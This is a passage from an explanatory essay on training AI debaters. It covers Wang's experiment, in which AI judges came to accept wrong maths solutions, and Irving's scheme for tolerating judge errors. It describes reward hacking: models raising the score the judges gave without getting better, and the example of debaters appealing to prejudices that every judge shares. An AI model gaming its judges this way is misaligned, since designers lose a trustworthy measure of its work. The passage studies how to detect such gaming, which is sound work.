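Wang's October 2026 experiment shows how to run such a test and how it can mislead. Wang trained two small models in 12 combinations with different AI judges, which accepted more and more wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. No combination raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Training the larger model on correct answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' approval was a poor substitute for an answer key.

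Accuracy on the training problems looked much better, rising early in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 24% to 39%, while accuracy on fresh problems did not improve. Where Wang checked, the model had mostly begun giving its usual answers more consistently. In 33 of 42 runs, the judge was already accepting many more wrong solutions before training accuracy peaked, so a designer watching only training accuracy would have missed the problem.

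In a moral debate, the other measures could be the share of factual claims that a checker finds false, the number of fallacies, or the verdicts of judges who took no part in training. Outside judges are a decent check. When Wang showed a judge from another company the wrong solutions that had fooled the training judges, it usually rejected most of them, but some still fooled it, on up to about a third of the solutions it would normally have rejected. The evidence is also limited to small models and AI judges on one kind of problem.

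The other criteria in the table can also serve as measures. For example, a designer who trains on endorsed changes of mind can track argument quality. But a measure stops being independent once it enters the reward, so designers should leave some criteria out of the reward and use them to check the result.

This test can discredit any criterion that designers can train on, though it can be applied to the idealized judge only through whatever proxy they use. It can't detect a failure that all the measures share. For example, if debaters learned to appeal to a prejudice common to every judge, the score they were trained on would rise without any other measure falling.

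### Letting a debater overrule some of the judges

Since tests will miss some errors, designers may want a debate that can tolerate them. Geoffrey Irving proposed one in a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. One debater defends a claim by breaking it into questions for human judges, and the other may replace up to that fraction of the judges' answers with its own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the defender can win only with an argument that holds up despite that many errors.

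Suppose Debater A's case for the market rests on 50 small questions and ε is 0.04. Debater B can then reject any two answers, so A's case must hold whichever two B rejects. To stop B from deciding opportunistically, the designers freeze a copy of B in advance and ask it which answers to reject. They also test the frozen copy on randomly chosen questions to check that it rejects no more than 4%.

It is unclear what the 4% is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of all the questions people normally face, B could overrule people's answers to every question about kidneys, because those questions are such a small part of the total. A reader of the post raised essentially this objection, using the example of computer programs. If it is a fraction of only the questions that arise in debates, B can overrule fewer answers, but the assumption about human error becomes much harder to justify, because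 trained debaters may steer toward questions that people get wrong.

Another commenter asked how to measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend longer on a sample of questions and checking how often the ordinary answers differ from theirs. Another suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress, then lowering it slightly. The first method works for a question such as how many sellers develop complications. For a question such as whether poverty invalidates consent, more time and expertise may only sharpen the disagreement, and "wrong on at most 4%" has no clear meaning without a correct answer. The designer could define an error as an answer that a slower panel would change, but this would miss errors caused by prejudices the panel shares. Moral errors also may not be rare, since one mistaken principle can affect every answer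 on a subject.

A weaker version of the idea needs no answer key. The designer changes a few of the judges' answers and checks whether the verdict on the market stays the same. This can give the designer reason to distrust a reward when the verdict depends on one hasty answer, but it can't detect a mistake that affects all the answers. Using this test to decide who wins would penalize honest debaters. Many good moral arguments depend on a single premise, and a debater who says which premise is decisive shows its opponent which answer to overrule.
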